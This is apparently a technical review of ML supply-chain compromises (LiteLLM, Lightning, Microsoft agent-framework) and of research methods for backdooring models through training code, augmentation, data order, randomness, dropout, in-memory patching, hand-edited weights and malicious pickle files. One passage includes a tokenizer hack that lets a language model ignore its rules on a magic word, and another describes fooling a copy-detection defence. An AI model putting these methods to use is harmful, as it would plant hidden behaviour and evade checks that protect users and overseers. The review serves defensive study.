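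A programming error exposed the attack. The start-up file launched the malware as a new Python process, which read the same start-up file and launched another, and so on until the machine ran out of resources and crashed. An engineer at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools, saw this happen on a machine where nobody had deliberately installed LiteLLM. A plugin for the code editor Cursor had brought it in as a transitive dependency. The engineer traced the cause with the help of an AI coding assistant, and FutureSearch reported the package to PyPI.

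The attackers seem to have tried to suppress the news. The LiteLLM owner's account closed the public discussion of the problem on GitHub, and hundreds of automated accounts flooded it with junk comments. FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attackers controlled the owner's account too.

#### How long the releases were online

LiteLLM's team says the malicious code was online for about 40 minutes, but PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when it blocks installation. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives approximately three hours. Claims of about five hours probably come from LiteLLM's advice to check anything installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, but 16:00 is when the team had finished deleting the files.

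PyPI's figure is the best of these because PyPI imposed the quarantine. The 40-minute figure also conflicts with PyPI's timeline, in which the first user report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and the quarantine followed 1 hour and 12 minutes later.

The download counts differ for the same reason. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes (Willison, 2026, *LiteLLM Hack*), while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole period. Neither count measures how many organisations lost data, because an automated build system may download the same package dozens of times a day.

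PyPI's count shows how quickly a bad release spreads. LiteLLM normally had around 1,700 installations a minute, and PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of them took the newest version. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM had version rules that allowed the malicious releases, so many users could receive one without choosing the version themselves. Users of LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-made bundle of the program and its libraries) were not affected, because the image used fixed versions.

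#### Who was affected

Mercor was the first organisation to publicly acknowledge that the campaign had hit it, according to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). The company recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In a statement reported by The Record, Mercor confirmed a security incident and said it was one of thousands of affected firms.

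It is less certain what the intruders took from Mercor. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have about 4 terabytes of data, including 939 gigabytes of source code. Fortune (2026) noted unconfirmed reports that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects. Meta stopped working with Mercor, according to a machine-generated summary in OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026). If the reports about datasets are true, a flaw in one library's build process exposed material that several of the largest AI companies use to train their models. That would be theft, though, and the reports do not describe anyone changing the data.

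Evidence of a much wider theft emerged in August, when the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports this finding and a similar estimate from another firm, CloudSEK. If a company's domain appears in the archive, someone stole data connected with that company, perhaps from one employee's laptop or a supplier's server. This doesn't show that the attackers entered the company's main systems, so Mercor's own confirmation is stronger evidence.

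### Lightning, April 2026

Lightning, formerly PyTorch Lightning, is a library that organises the training of PyTorch models, so its code can access the training examples and the model weights. On 30 April 2026, someone published two malicious releases, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, that stole passwords.

The background process that started on import downloaded Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, and used it to execute an 11.4-megabyte file of deliberately unreadable code. SecHub's *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security* lists the malware's targets as cloud credentials, browser data and files of environment settings. Using Bun lets attackers reuse malware written for npm against Python users, and related attacks had happened on npm that same week.

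Detection was much faster than for LiteLLM. The security firm Socket flagged the releases within 18 minutes, according to Borecraft (2026), a little-known technology site. A user also described the suspicious background process on the project's GitHub page. The AI-written news site Machine Herald (2026), citing The Hacker News, reports that the releases were quarantined 42 minutes after publication. These timings are second-hand, and Lightning AI, the company behind the library, gives no timings in its advisory.

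Lightning has not explained how the attackers got in. The root cause was still under investigation when the advisory was last updated, on 12 May. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026) and Corgea's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026) both reproduce the advisory with the same wording on this point. It is therefore unclear whether Lightning lost a publishing token, as LiteLLM did, or lost control of its build system, as Ultralytics did.

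The attackers have also not been identified. Researchers connected the malware to a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud because it resembled the code in other recent attacks, including the one on LiteLLM. Somebody using TeamPCP's name claimed responsibility while the releases were still online. Safety's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* cautions that the claim is unverified and could be an attempt to mislead. On 11 May, attackers in the wider campaign also published a malicious version of mistralai, the AI company Mistral's package for using its models.

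### LiteLLM again, October 2026

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. It moved releases to a private repository, adopted Trusted Publishing, signed its container images and required each release to be approved by an account tied to one laptop in its office. On 21 October 2026, the new process built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental system for running coding agents. The team noticed, removed the file and listed the keys it needed to revoke, but never revoked the master key. On 10 October an attacker used that key to enter the system, which held a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. Some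 early press reports say the attacker found the tokens in log files. LiteLLM suspected this at first but issued a correction two days later.

With the owner's token, the attacker ran workflows that extracted further secrets, including the tokens of two engineers. The attacker tried to change the release process in the normal way, but nobody approved the change. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off this protection and pointed the process at a copy of the code in a repository called Berri-AI/litellm. The real one is BerriAI/litellm, without the hyphen. The look-alike name made the changed line in the company's own release settings look ordinary.

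The rule about the office laptop might have blocked the last step, but LiteLLM had relaxed it that week to let any two engineers issue a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang concede that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the rule anyway.

The malicious release was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, and the container images stayed up until 14:20. Two start-up files ran the malware whenever Python started. One stole credentials, including the login files of AI coding assistants, and the other opened a channel for further commands. Antipov found no published count of victims and no evidence tying this attack to the one in March.

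### Microsoft's agent-framework, November 2026

Less than a month later, on 17 November, attackers published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's official library for building AI agents. The package has about 190,000 downloads a month, far fewer than LiteLLM. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that both versions, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, used a start-up file and relied on the genuine core library, so the framework worked normally while the malware ran.

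Like the earlier malware, it copied passwords and keys, but it also requested new access tokens from Azure and the build system. StepSecurity, one of three firms that caught the releases, could not confirm that any request succeeded. If one did, changing every stored password would not have locked the attackers out, because tokens a cloud provider has already issued can remain valid.

*Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the attackers published two malicious versions of the package within roughly half an hour. They uploaded the second after PyPI had quarantined the first, so the quarantine had not stopped them from publishing more.

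## How can altered training code put a backdoor into a model?

The malicious packages described so far stole passwords or mined cryptocurrency. Some of them, such as Lightning, also run code while a model trains, so an attacker could use them to change what the model learns. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found a way to do this by altering only the code that computes the model's loss, or error.

### A second task hidden in the loss

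Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call their attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the running code or the finished model. The attacker does know the task, the likely model designs and the general kind of data. The malicious code changes only the loss that the optimizer uses to adjust the model's weights. It cannot adjust the weights itself, and the rest of the training program, including the optimizer, stays the same.

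In the refund project, the usual loss for a single request is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. If that probability is 96%, the loss is 0.04, and if it is 4%, the loss is 3.2. The program averages these losses over a batch of perhaps 32 requests.

The altered function first computes this ordinary loss, ℓₘ. It then copies the requests, writes "greetings from Ostend" over a random part of each copy and labels every copy "pay". It runs the model on the copies and computes a backdoor loss, ℓₘ*, which measures how far the model is from answering "pay" to all of them. If the model at first gives "pay" a 4% chance for a dubious request containing the phrase, the backdoor loss for that request is 3.2. Once the model gives "pay" a 98% chance, the loss falls to 0.02. The copies exist only in memory and only during that step.

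The function then returns a weighted sum of the two losses:

ℓ = α₀ℓₘ + α₁ℓₘ*

Minimizing the combined loss trains the model on both its normal task and the backdoor task. An attacker can add a third term to the loss that trains the model to get past backdoor detectors.

The attacker has to know which of the model's outputs means "pay" and choose a trigger that suits the data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that white pixels would not work as a trigger in Arctic photos. In a general training library, the code would have to check that a project was suitable before doing anything. The attack is easier for someone who is targeting a particular company, or who controls a library for one kind of task. However, it can reach companies that other backdoor attacks mostly cannot. Li and colleagues note that many organisations train on private data, on their own machines, with access only for trusted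 staff. These organisations still use outside code, which can bring the attack in.

### How the code balances the two losses

The coefficients α₀ and α₁ set how much each loss counts. If α₁ is too small, the model never learns the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at sorting refunds and the shop may never use it. An attacker who trained the model could try several values and keep the best, but a blind attacker cannot measure the results or change the coefficients later. The right values depend on the data and the model, and the best balance may also shift during training because the two losses fall at different rates.

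Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore have the code work out the coefficients during training, with a method called the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA). It uses the gradient of each loss. A gradient is a list with one number for each of the model's weights, and it gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The optimizer moves the weights the opposite way. MGDA chooses the coefficients that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

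minimise ‖α₀∇ℓₘ + α₁∇ℓₘ*‖², where α₀ + α₁ = 1 and neither is negative.

Suppose a toy model has two weights, its main loss has the gradient (3, 0), and its backdoor loss has the gradient (0, 1). The combined gradient is (3α₀, α₁), with squared length 9α₀² + α₁². Since α₁ = 1 − α₀, this equals 9α₀² + (1 − α₀)², which is smallest when 18α₀ = 2(1 − α₀). That gives α₀ = 0.1, α₁ = 0.9, and a combined gradient of (0.3, 0.9).

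A small step lowers each loss by about the step size times the inner product of that loss's gradient with the combined gradient. The inner product is 3 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.9 for the main loss and 0 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for the backdoor loss, so a step size of 0.01 lowers both by about 0.009. With equal coefficients of 0.5, the combined gradient would be (1.5, 0.5) and the inner products would be 4.5 and 0.5, so the main loss would fall nine times as fast as the backdoor loss.

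The two inner products match because the combined gradient is the shortest combination of the two gradients. If one inner product were larger, shifting some of the coefficient from that loss to the other would make the combined gradient shorter. The exception is when the shortest combination uses only one of the two gradients. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the shortest combination is zero, so no small step can lower both losses. This is another reason for the attacker to choose a rare trigger.

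Fixed coefficients did almost as well as MGDA in the one experiment that compared the two methods. The model read two-digit numbers and had two backdoors, one that made it add the digits and one that made it multiply them. With fixed, equal coefficients, it read 94.5% of ordinary numbers correctly and got 93% to 94% of the sums and products right. With MGDA, the figures were 96.0% and about 95%. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe the gain on the main task as at least 3%, but the figures in their table differ by only 1.6 percentage points. MGDA is useful mainly because a blind attacker cannot know beforehand whether a particular set of fixed coefficients will work.

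### What the experiments found

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried the attack on several kinds of model. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for a clean model and the second for the backdoored one.

| Main task | Trigger | Attacker's answer | Main-task accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects (trained from scratch) | Pattern of 9 pixels | "Hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
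| Recognise objects (already trained, then updated) | One pixel | "Hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognise objects (already trained, then updated) | A toy in the photo | "Hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Count faces | One pixel | Which person is in the photo | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Rate film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | "Positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

The object models used ImageNet, a standard collection with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. Main-task accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points across the five experiments.

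The film-review experiment is the closest to the refund project. The attack code was in a modified copy of the transformers library. During training, it inserted the name of Ed Wood, a director famous for bad films, into reviews and labelled them positive. The trained model rated real reviews as positive if they mentioned him, including one whose writer complained that even Ed Wood would have made a better film. The clean model's figure was already 53%, probably because about half of all the reviews are positive, so the backdoor accounts for about 45 points of the 98%.

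The face counter's backdoor is of a different type because its trigger switches the model to another task. Normally the model reports whether a photo shows one, two, three, four or at least five people. When one pixel is switched off, it uses the same five outputs to report which of four chosen people is present, or that none of them is. Someone who could see only the published head counts could use this to track a person. The 62% success rate is far above the clean model's 4%, but too low for reliable tracking. This attack is also less blind than the others, because the code needs to identify the people in each photo to create the training labels, using either tags stored with the picture or its own face-recognition model.

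### The cost in time and memory

The attack requires extra computation. An ordinary training step has one forward pass, in which the model produces its answers, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. The attack adds a forward pass for the copies with the trigger and two backward passes to find the coefficients. A backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, by a common rule of thumb, so an attacked step would take two to three times as long as an ordinary one. The extra forward pass also stores its intermediate results, which takes up memory on the graphics card.

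The attacker can considerably reduce this extra computation. The code can reuse coefficients it has already computed, or wait until the model is nearly trained, which it can detect when the loss levels off. It can also leave most batches unaltered, because the backdoor is usually much easier to learn than the main task. In one version of the film-review attack, the code altered only 10% of the batches and replaced half of the reviews in each. Main-task accuracy ranged from 90.7% to 91.4% without the attack and from 90.4% to 91.2% with it, depending on the training settings.

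To notice the slowdown, a user would have to know how long training should take, which depends on the graphics card, the batch size and many other settings. Running out of memory is not a clear sign either, because programs often do so without an attack. An analyst who trains a new model on a rented machine has no earlier run to compare with. A team that retrains the same model on the same machine every night could spot the delay more easily, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov accept that a stable baseline could expose the attack. Even then, the team might blame the delay on an ordinary library update.

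A careful reader of the source code could find the attack too, since the altered loss function visibly computes more than the original. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also propose an automatic check that compares the operations used to compute each loss value with a signed reference copy. But reading the public repository would not have revealed the malware in LiteLLM, because the attackers added it only to the published package.

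### Data augmentation

An attack restricted to the loss function is a demanding test of what malicious code can do, but a real attacker with code in the training process would not be limited in this way. Image projects in particular already have a step that changes the training examples, called data augmentation. A library rotates, flips or blurs the pictures at random so that the model learns to recognise a cat at any angle.

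*Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) hid triggers in the data augmentation step. The simplest attack in the paper randomly picks some of the images in each batch, transforms them in a particular way, such as rotating them by 45 degrees, and changes their labels to one the attacker chose. The model learns to give that label to any image rotated by 45 degrees. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the attack success rate was 100%, compared with 10% for a clean model. Main-task accuracy was 94.7%, slightly higher than the clean model's 94.4%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the attack also succeeded every time and lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

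This attack computes no extra gradients and doesn't balance two losses. For a simple backdoor with a single answer, mixing in some mislabelled examples seems to be enough. MGDA is more useful for complicated backdoors, such as the one that adds and multiplies digits, where Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found it did better than any fixed share of poisoned examples.

The simple attack changes labels, which a rotation function has no reason to do, so anyone who checked the labels after augmentation could notice it. An attacker can disguise the change as CutMix, a genuine technique that pastes part of one picture into another and adjusts the label to match. With CutMix as the trigger, Rance and colleagues reached about 99% attack success on both CIFAR sets, but only 81% to 84% on handwritten digits.

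Their second attack leaves the labels unchanged. It uses an augmentation tool containing a neural network that generates new pictures from the training images. The attacker trains this generator to sometimes turn a picture of a 1 into a picture of a 0 with the trigger on it. The new picture keeps the label 1, so a model trained on it learns to read a 0 with the trigger as a 1. Inspecting the tool's code would not reveal this malicious behaviour, because it is in the generator's weights.

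It worked poorly as a practical attack. In the best case for handwritten digits, the attack success rate was 99.7%, but main-task accuracy fell from 99.3% to 83.3%, a drop users would notice. On a set of characters from many alphabets, accuracy fell from 84% to 53% or less. Rance and colleagues suspect that this type of generator was a bad choice, so another might do better. More recently, *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) proposed placing the trigger in the internal representation from which Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, produces a picture.

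### The order of the examples

An attacker can influence a model without changing a single example or label, by choosing the order in which the model sees them. Training programs normally shuffle the examples and work through them in batches. A full pass through the data is called an epoch. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, explain why the order matters by writing out the weights after one epoch of N batches:

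θₙ₊₁ = θ₁ − η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ₁) + η² Σⱼ Σₖ﹤ⱼ ∇∇Lⱼ(θ₁) ∇Lₖ(θ₁) + smaller terms

The left side is the weights after all N steps, θ₁ is the starting weights, η is the step size and Lⱼ is the loss on batch j. The first sum adds up the gradients of all the batches and is the same in any order. The second sum pairs each batch with the batches that came before it, so it depends on their order. With random shuffling, the effects of order are mostly harmless, but an attacker can arrange the batches to make them as damaging as possible.

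The attacker's code trains a small model alongside the real one and uses it to estimate which examples are hard. After observing one epoch of training, the code starts to rearrange the data. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, changing only the order of the batches reduced accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. Regrouping the examples so that hard ones shared batches reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. The attack was less effective against a model that sorted news articles by topic. Reordering the batches had almost no effect, while regrouping the articles lowered accuracy from 91% to as little as 57%.

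Altered training code can plant a backdoor without training the model on any images that contain the trigger. The attack by Shumailov and colleagues works because the optimizer uses only a batch's combined gradient, and very different examples can produce similar gradients. The code first builds a batch of images with the trigger and the wrong label and computes its gradient. It then draws 300 random batches of clean images and trains on the one with the most similar gradient, which changes the model in nearly the same way as the poisoned batch would have. Most models learned the backdoor after three to five such batches.

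Success rates varied widely with the trigger and the model used to compute gradients. The best trigger, a flag-like pattern across the whole image, had a success rate of 91% when the code could use the real model, plus or minus 13 points depending on the attacker's chosen answer. With the small stand-in model, the rate was between 49% and 68%, with an even wider spread. A trigger of nine white lines reached 34% at best, compared with about 10% for a clean model and over 99% for ordinary poisoned data. The 91% figure is more relevant to a malicious library, because code in the training process can reach the real model. An attacker who controlled only the disk or storage system would have to use the stand-in.

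The backdoor attack can also change more than the order of the training examples. Because it chooses which batches to use, some examples can appear several times and others not at all. A log of which records the program used, and how often, could reveal this, but it would not reveal a pure change of order. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attackers who work together against machine-learning systems, lists a follow-up called TOGA that optimises the trigger for this type of attack.

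Rance and colleagues combined the idea with augmentation in their third attack. AugMix normally blends several random transformations of the same picture. The attacker's version chooses the blend, adjusting it 200 times for each batch to make the gradient resemble that of a poisoned batch. Unmodified AugMix might have produced any of the resulting images, and the labels are correct. On CIFAR-10 the attack success rate reached 95.8%, but main-task accuracy fell from 83.8% to 79.1%, and the search slowed training noticeably. The success rate was higher than the 91% from choosing batches, though the two experiments used different models and batch sizes. The test also favoured the attacker, whose stand-in model had the same design as the model under attack.

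### Random numbers

Shuffling and augmentation both depend on random numbers, which usually come from a library. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) tested what an attacker could do by altering only the random number generator. They targeted randomised smoothing rather than planting a backdoor. Randomised smoothing checks how easily small changes to an input could mislead a model. It adds random noise to the input thousands of times and counts the model's answers. If one answer is clearly the most common, the method certifies a radius, and with high probability no change smaller than that radius will alter the answer.

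The noise has to follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Dahiya and colleagues modified the default random number generator in NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work, so that the noise was slightly lopsided or bunched up. One version changed only the bit that determines whether the noise is positive or negative, in some of the 64-bit numbers. In tests on 500 images, the strongest setting inflated the certified radius more than twofold for 18% of them, and 81-fold in the worst case. The user would then believe the model was much harder to fool than it was.

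They also report that NIST's randomness tests fail to catch the attack, but this is true only for small samples. When they tested a million bits at a time, three of the NIST tests caught every version with confidence. The pass rates of the subtlest versions dropped clearly only above 100,000 bits, far more than the 100-bit minimum NIST recommends for those three tests. A separate test of whether the numbers follow a bell curve caught all but one of the versions they tried it on, and the one it missed inflated the radius sixfold at most. So a user who ran the right tests on enough data would probably find the change, but few people test a random number generator before training a model.

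Altered random numbers can produce a true backdoor in at least one type of model. A random-feature model passes each input through a fixed set of randomly chosen functions and trains only a simple classifier on the results. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that an attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the choice of those functions, leaving the rest of the training code unchanged. The attacker can then flip the model's answer on any input by making a small, secret change to that input. According to *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), even someone with full access to the weights could not tell such a model from a clean one, provided that a certain mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. This proof does not apply to deep neural networks, which are what most teams train.

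### Initial weights and dropout

Training starts from random weights, which a library usually chooses as well. *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning* (2019) describes how an attacker can pick starting weights that ruin the training. Many networks use neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative. If the starting weights make a neuron's input negative for every example, its output and gradient are always zero, so the optimizer never changes its weights. If enough neurons are in this state, the model cannot learn.

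That attack is meant to reduce accuracy or lengthen training, and a user would probably just restart training. Choosing initial weights that lead to one specific hidden behaviour looks much harder, because training changes the weights so much. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025), which is not about attacks, found that the starting weights affect how easily small input changes can fool the finished model. In its analysis, this effect fades as the number of epochs grows.

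Dropout, a standard way to stop a model from memorising its training examples, gives an attacker more control because it acts at every training step. Each time, it switches off a random share of the neurons, often half, and scales up the rest to compensate. In *Dropout Attacks*, Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023) changed only which neurons were switched off. The number switched off and the scaling stayed correct, so a check on the inputs and outputs of the dropout step would find nothing wrong.

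A crude version of the attack, which always switched off the same half of each batch, lowered accuracy by only about three points. Switching off the most active neurons was far more effective and reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. Another version switched off as many neurons as it could for one category of images, and the finished model almost never recognised that category. This version needed the correct label of every example, which dropout code does not normally receive, so an attacker who had replaced only the dropout function could not use it without further changes.

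The subtlest version reduced a category's precision, which is the share of images assigned to it that belong there. On CIFAR-100, precision for the chosen category fell from 81.7% to 47.1%, while overall accuracy stayed within its normal range. Yuan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use this to weaken a company's malware detector. This attack would be harder to hide in the refund model, which has only two answers. Each CIFAR-100 category contains only 1% of the images, so mistakes in one hardly affect overall accuracy. If half of the requests the refund model paid should have gone to a human, its overall accuracy would drop sharply. This version also has no trigger, so the attacker cannot turn the fault on and off, and tests on ordinary requests can measure it.

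### Large language models

The film-review model is a language model, but with 82 million weights it is tiny by current standards. A limited search for 2025 and 2026 work on poisoned training code for large language models found papers on poisoned data instead. The search did not cover reinforcement learning, so relevant experiments may well exist.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) plant backdoors in models that act as agents by poisoning the text from which a model first learns language. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes attacks on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular task, as training on poisoned examples. It objects that most of these attacks assume full access to the fine-tuning data, and that some need to poison at least 5% of it, which may be unrealistic.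 Neither requirement would be much of an obstacle for malicious training code, which handles every example and can alter any number of them.

*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) assumes that the attacker can change the training data but not the training process. The paper's argument is that anyone can publish code on GitHub and wait for a model developer to collect it, whereas access to a model's internals is hard to get. The attack on Lightning makes the claim about access less convincing, since the library's code can access the weights.

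In principle, the blind attack also works on fine-tuning with little change. The loss for a language model measures how well it predicts each word of the desired response. Altered code could copy a training example, add the trigger to the prompt and substitute a response the attacker chose. The transformers library computes the loss inside each model's code, which gives the attacker an obvious place to make the change. But the attacker would have to supply whole responses that fit the prompts, whereas for the refund model the label "pay" is enough. The extra passes would also be easier to notice, because companies that spend heavily on a training run usually monitor its speed closely.

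In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An attacker who controlled the reward function could give high scores to the desired behaviour whenever the prompt contained the trigger. But a reward can reinforce only what the model already does at least occasionally. The model might therefore never learn a backdoor that needs an unusual response, such as a particular piece of malicious code, unless the attacker had also altered an earlier stage of training.

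## How can a model be altered after training, in its file, its compiler or the code that runs it?

An attacker who did not tamper with training can still change how the finished model behaves. When the shop's server starts, it loads the refund model and the libraries that the serving program imports. A malicious library can change the model's answers without modifying the model's file.

### Functions replaced in memory

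In the demonstration by Gao and colleagues, importing an unrelated package set PyTorch's pi to 3.0. This works because Python lets any package in a program assign a new value to a name in PyTorch, including pi. The order of the imports doesn't matter, because Python loads PyTorch only once and gives the same altered copy to every part of the program that imports it. A package can replace one of PyTorch's functions with its own in the same way.

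This is enough to plant a backdoor without any training. The malicious package replaces the function that computes the model's prediction. The new function calls the original and returns its answer, unless a handful of pixels have secret values, in which case it returns the attacker's answer. In the refund project, it would return "pay" whenever the input contained "greetings from Ostend". A few unremarkable pixels are enough because the code detects them with a simple comparison, whereas a model has to learn to recognise an ordinary trigger.

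With a language model, the package can alter the tokenizer instead. Gao and colleagues' version adds to every prompt a sentence that lets the model ignore its rules if the user mentions a magic word. A filter on the user's input won't detect the sentence, because the tokenizer adds it after the filter runs.

Another of their examples concerns image scaling. Programs usually shrink photos before passing them to a model, and some methods keep only a few of the original pixels. An attacker can set those pixels so that a photo shows one thing at full size and something else once it has shrunk. Averaging all the pixels in each area prevents this. The malicious package redefines the averaging setting so that it selects an unsafe method, while the analyst's code still specifies the safe one.

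A package can also feed false values to a defence. Some services try to prevent model copying by rejecting users whose queries often give the top two answers nearly equal probabilities. The package replaces the function that turns the model's raw scores into probabilities, so that the top answer always has a clear lead. The defence then detects nothing unusual, and the model's answers stay the same. If the service screens each prompt with a separate program, the package can send that program a harmless prompt in place of the real one.

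Tools that look for malicious packages commonly watch for network traffic and sensitive system calls (requests to the operating system, such as to start another program), but none of these changes needs either. Checking PyTorch's files on disk would not help, because the package alters only the copy in memory. The package could also overwrite any hash check that ran inside the program. Gao and colleagues recommend searching the source code of every dependency for attempts to change another package's variables, something ordinary packages rarely do. An attacker can make that search harder by hiding the code in a compiled component.

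All these attacks are proofs of concept, and the paper gives no detection rates for real scanners. One of its code sketches lists five secret pixel positions but only four values, so it would not work as written. But replacing functions is ordinary Python behaviour, so there is little doubt that it can be done. Retraining the model would not remove such a backdoor, because the backdoor is in the library. The shop would have to remove the library and restart the program.

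A replaced prediction function can also leak the model itself, for example by hiding the weights in the pictures an image generator produces. Each pixel has three colour values, and changing the last bit of each makes no visible difference. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 3 × 256 × 256 = 196,608 colour values, so it can hide that many bits, or 24 KB. A model with seven billion weights of two bytes each takes up 14 GB. Leaking all of it would take about 570,000 pictures, or six and a half days at one picture per second. Pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels hold 16 times as much, so about 36,000 would be enough. The attacker would also need the pictures in their original form, because JPEG compression would destroy the hidden bits.

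### Weights edited by hand

An intruder who can write to the shop's model registry can add a backdoor without a malicious library, by changing the numbers in the model file. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) showed that this requires neither training nor the original training data.

The attacker first switches off the model's neurons one at a time, using about 100 sample inputs, to find the ones it hardly needs. Among these, the attacker chooses neurons that already respond somewhat differently when the trigger is present, then increases the weights leading into them until the responses with and without the trigger overlap by less than 1%. Finally, the attacker strengthens the connections from these neurons to the answer the attacker wants. In image models, the attacker also replaces a few of the early filters, which detect simple shapes, with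 copies of the trigger pattern.

Hong and colleagues tested this on four image tasks and several network designs. The attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time and lowered accuracy by at most about three percentage points. They needed only 50 to 250 sample images. Each backdoor took a few minutes to make in a simple network and an hour in the largest one, a face-recognition model. All these networks are small by current standards.

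Fine-tuning the model on clean data should weaken the backdoor. To protect the backdoor, Hong and colleagues adjusted the chosen neurons to be inactive on ordinary inputs, so that fine-tuning would not change the weights leading into them. After five epochs of fine-tuning, the attack success rate had fallen by about 11% but was still at least 88% in every test. They concede that enough fine-tuning will always defeat the backdoor, because it eventually amounts to training from scratch.

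By contrast, when Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested hand-edited weights for comparison in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, a single epoch of fine-tuning removed the backdoor. Their copy of the attack was weaker to begin with. They were also adapting a model trained on German road signs to Belgian ones, while Hong and colleagues kept the task the same. New data probably activates neurons that were silent on the old data, and the protection then fails. A shop that updates its refund model with this year's requests is closer to the test by Hong and colleagues, so fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor from its model.

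### Code that runs when the file opens

A file can hold correct weights and still produce a wrong model if it also contains a program that alters the weights as they load. Pickle files can contain such a program. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *Never a dill moment* (2021), attributes the format's popularity to its convenience, since pickle comes with Python, handles almost any object and lets people pause training and continue later.

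A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding saved objects, which Python carries out when it loads the file. Some instructions call functions, normally to create something harmless such as an array of weights, but an attacker can insert a call that runs any Python code.

Most malicious model files attack the machine that loads them. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks*, a two-part article from 2024, describes a method called Sleepy Pickle that attacks the model instead. Code inserted in the pickle file waits until the model is in memory, then changes some of its weights or replaces its functions.

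In one demonstration, the code altered a few weights of GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019, to make it treat "drinking bleach cures the flu" as a fact. This added less than 0.1% to the size of the file. The code checked the computer's time zone first, so an attacker could target one region and leave everyone else with a normal model. A second demonstration recorded the private text that users gave the model and returned it to anyone who entered a secret word. A third added malicious links to summaries of web pages. Trail of Bits gives no success rates for these demonstrations and doesn't say how much the altered weights affected the model's other answers.

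The altered file stores the same weights as the original, but the extra code changes its hash. Trail of Bits is therefore only partly right that comparing files cannot reveal the change. Anyone who checked the file against a trustworthy hash of the original could notice it, though apparently none of the people who commented on the mismatched Caffe model had done so. Checking only the model file isn't enough, because the malicious pickle can be another file, such as saved settings, that the program opens alongside the model.

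Fine-tuning can spread the attack. In the second part of the article, Trail of Bits presents Sticky Pickle, which copies its code into each new version of the model that the user saves and disguises the code to get past scanners. To remove it, the shop would have to start again from clean weights in a program that had never opened the infected file.

Existing scanners for pickle files seem to work poorly. *SafePickle* (2026) tested four of them on 727 files from Hugging Face. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of malicious files caught with the share of alarms that were correct, ranged from 7% to 63%. The paper's own detector scored 90% on those files and 81% on a separate collection, where the best rival method scored 76%.

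Trail of Bits advises using SafeTensors, a format that stores weights without runnable instructions. Changing formats does not always solve the problem, because other formats besides pickle can run code. The *Machine Learning Attack Series* on the security blog Embrace The Red shows a file for Keras, another neural network library, that ran added code as soon as it loaded. Keras's newer format blocks such code by default, but its older formats do not. ModelScan, one of the four scanners in the *SafePickle* test, caught the malicious Keras file but rated the danger only medium.

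### Backdoors in the architecture

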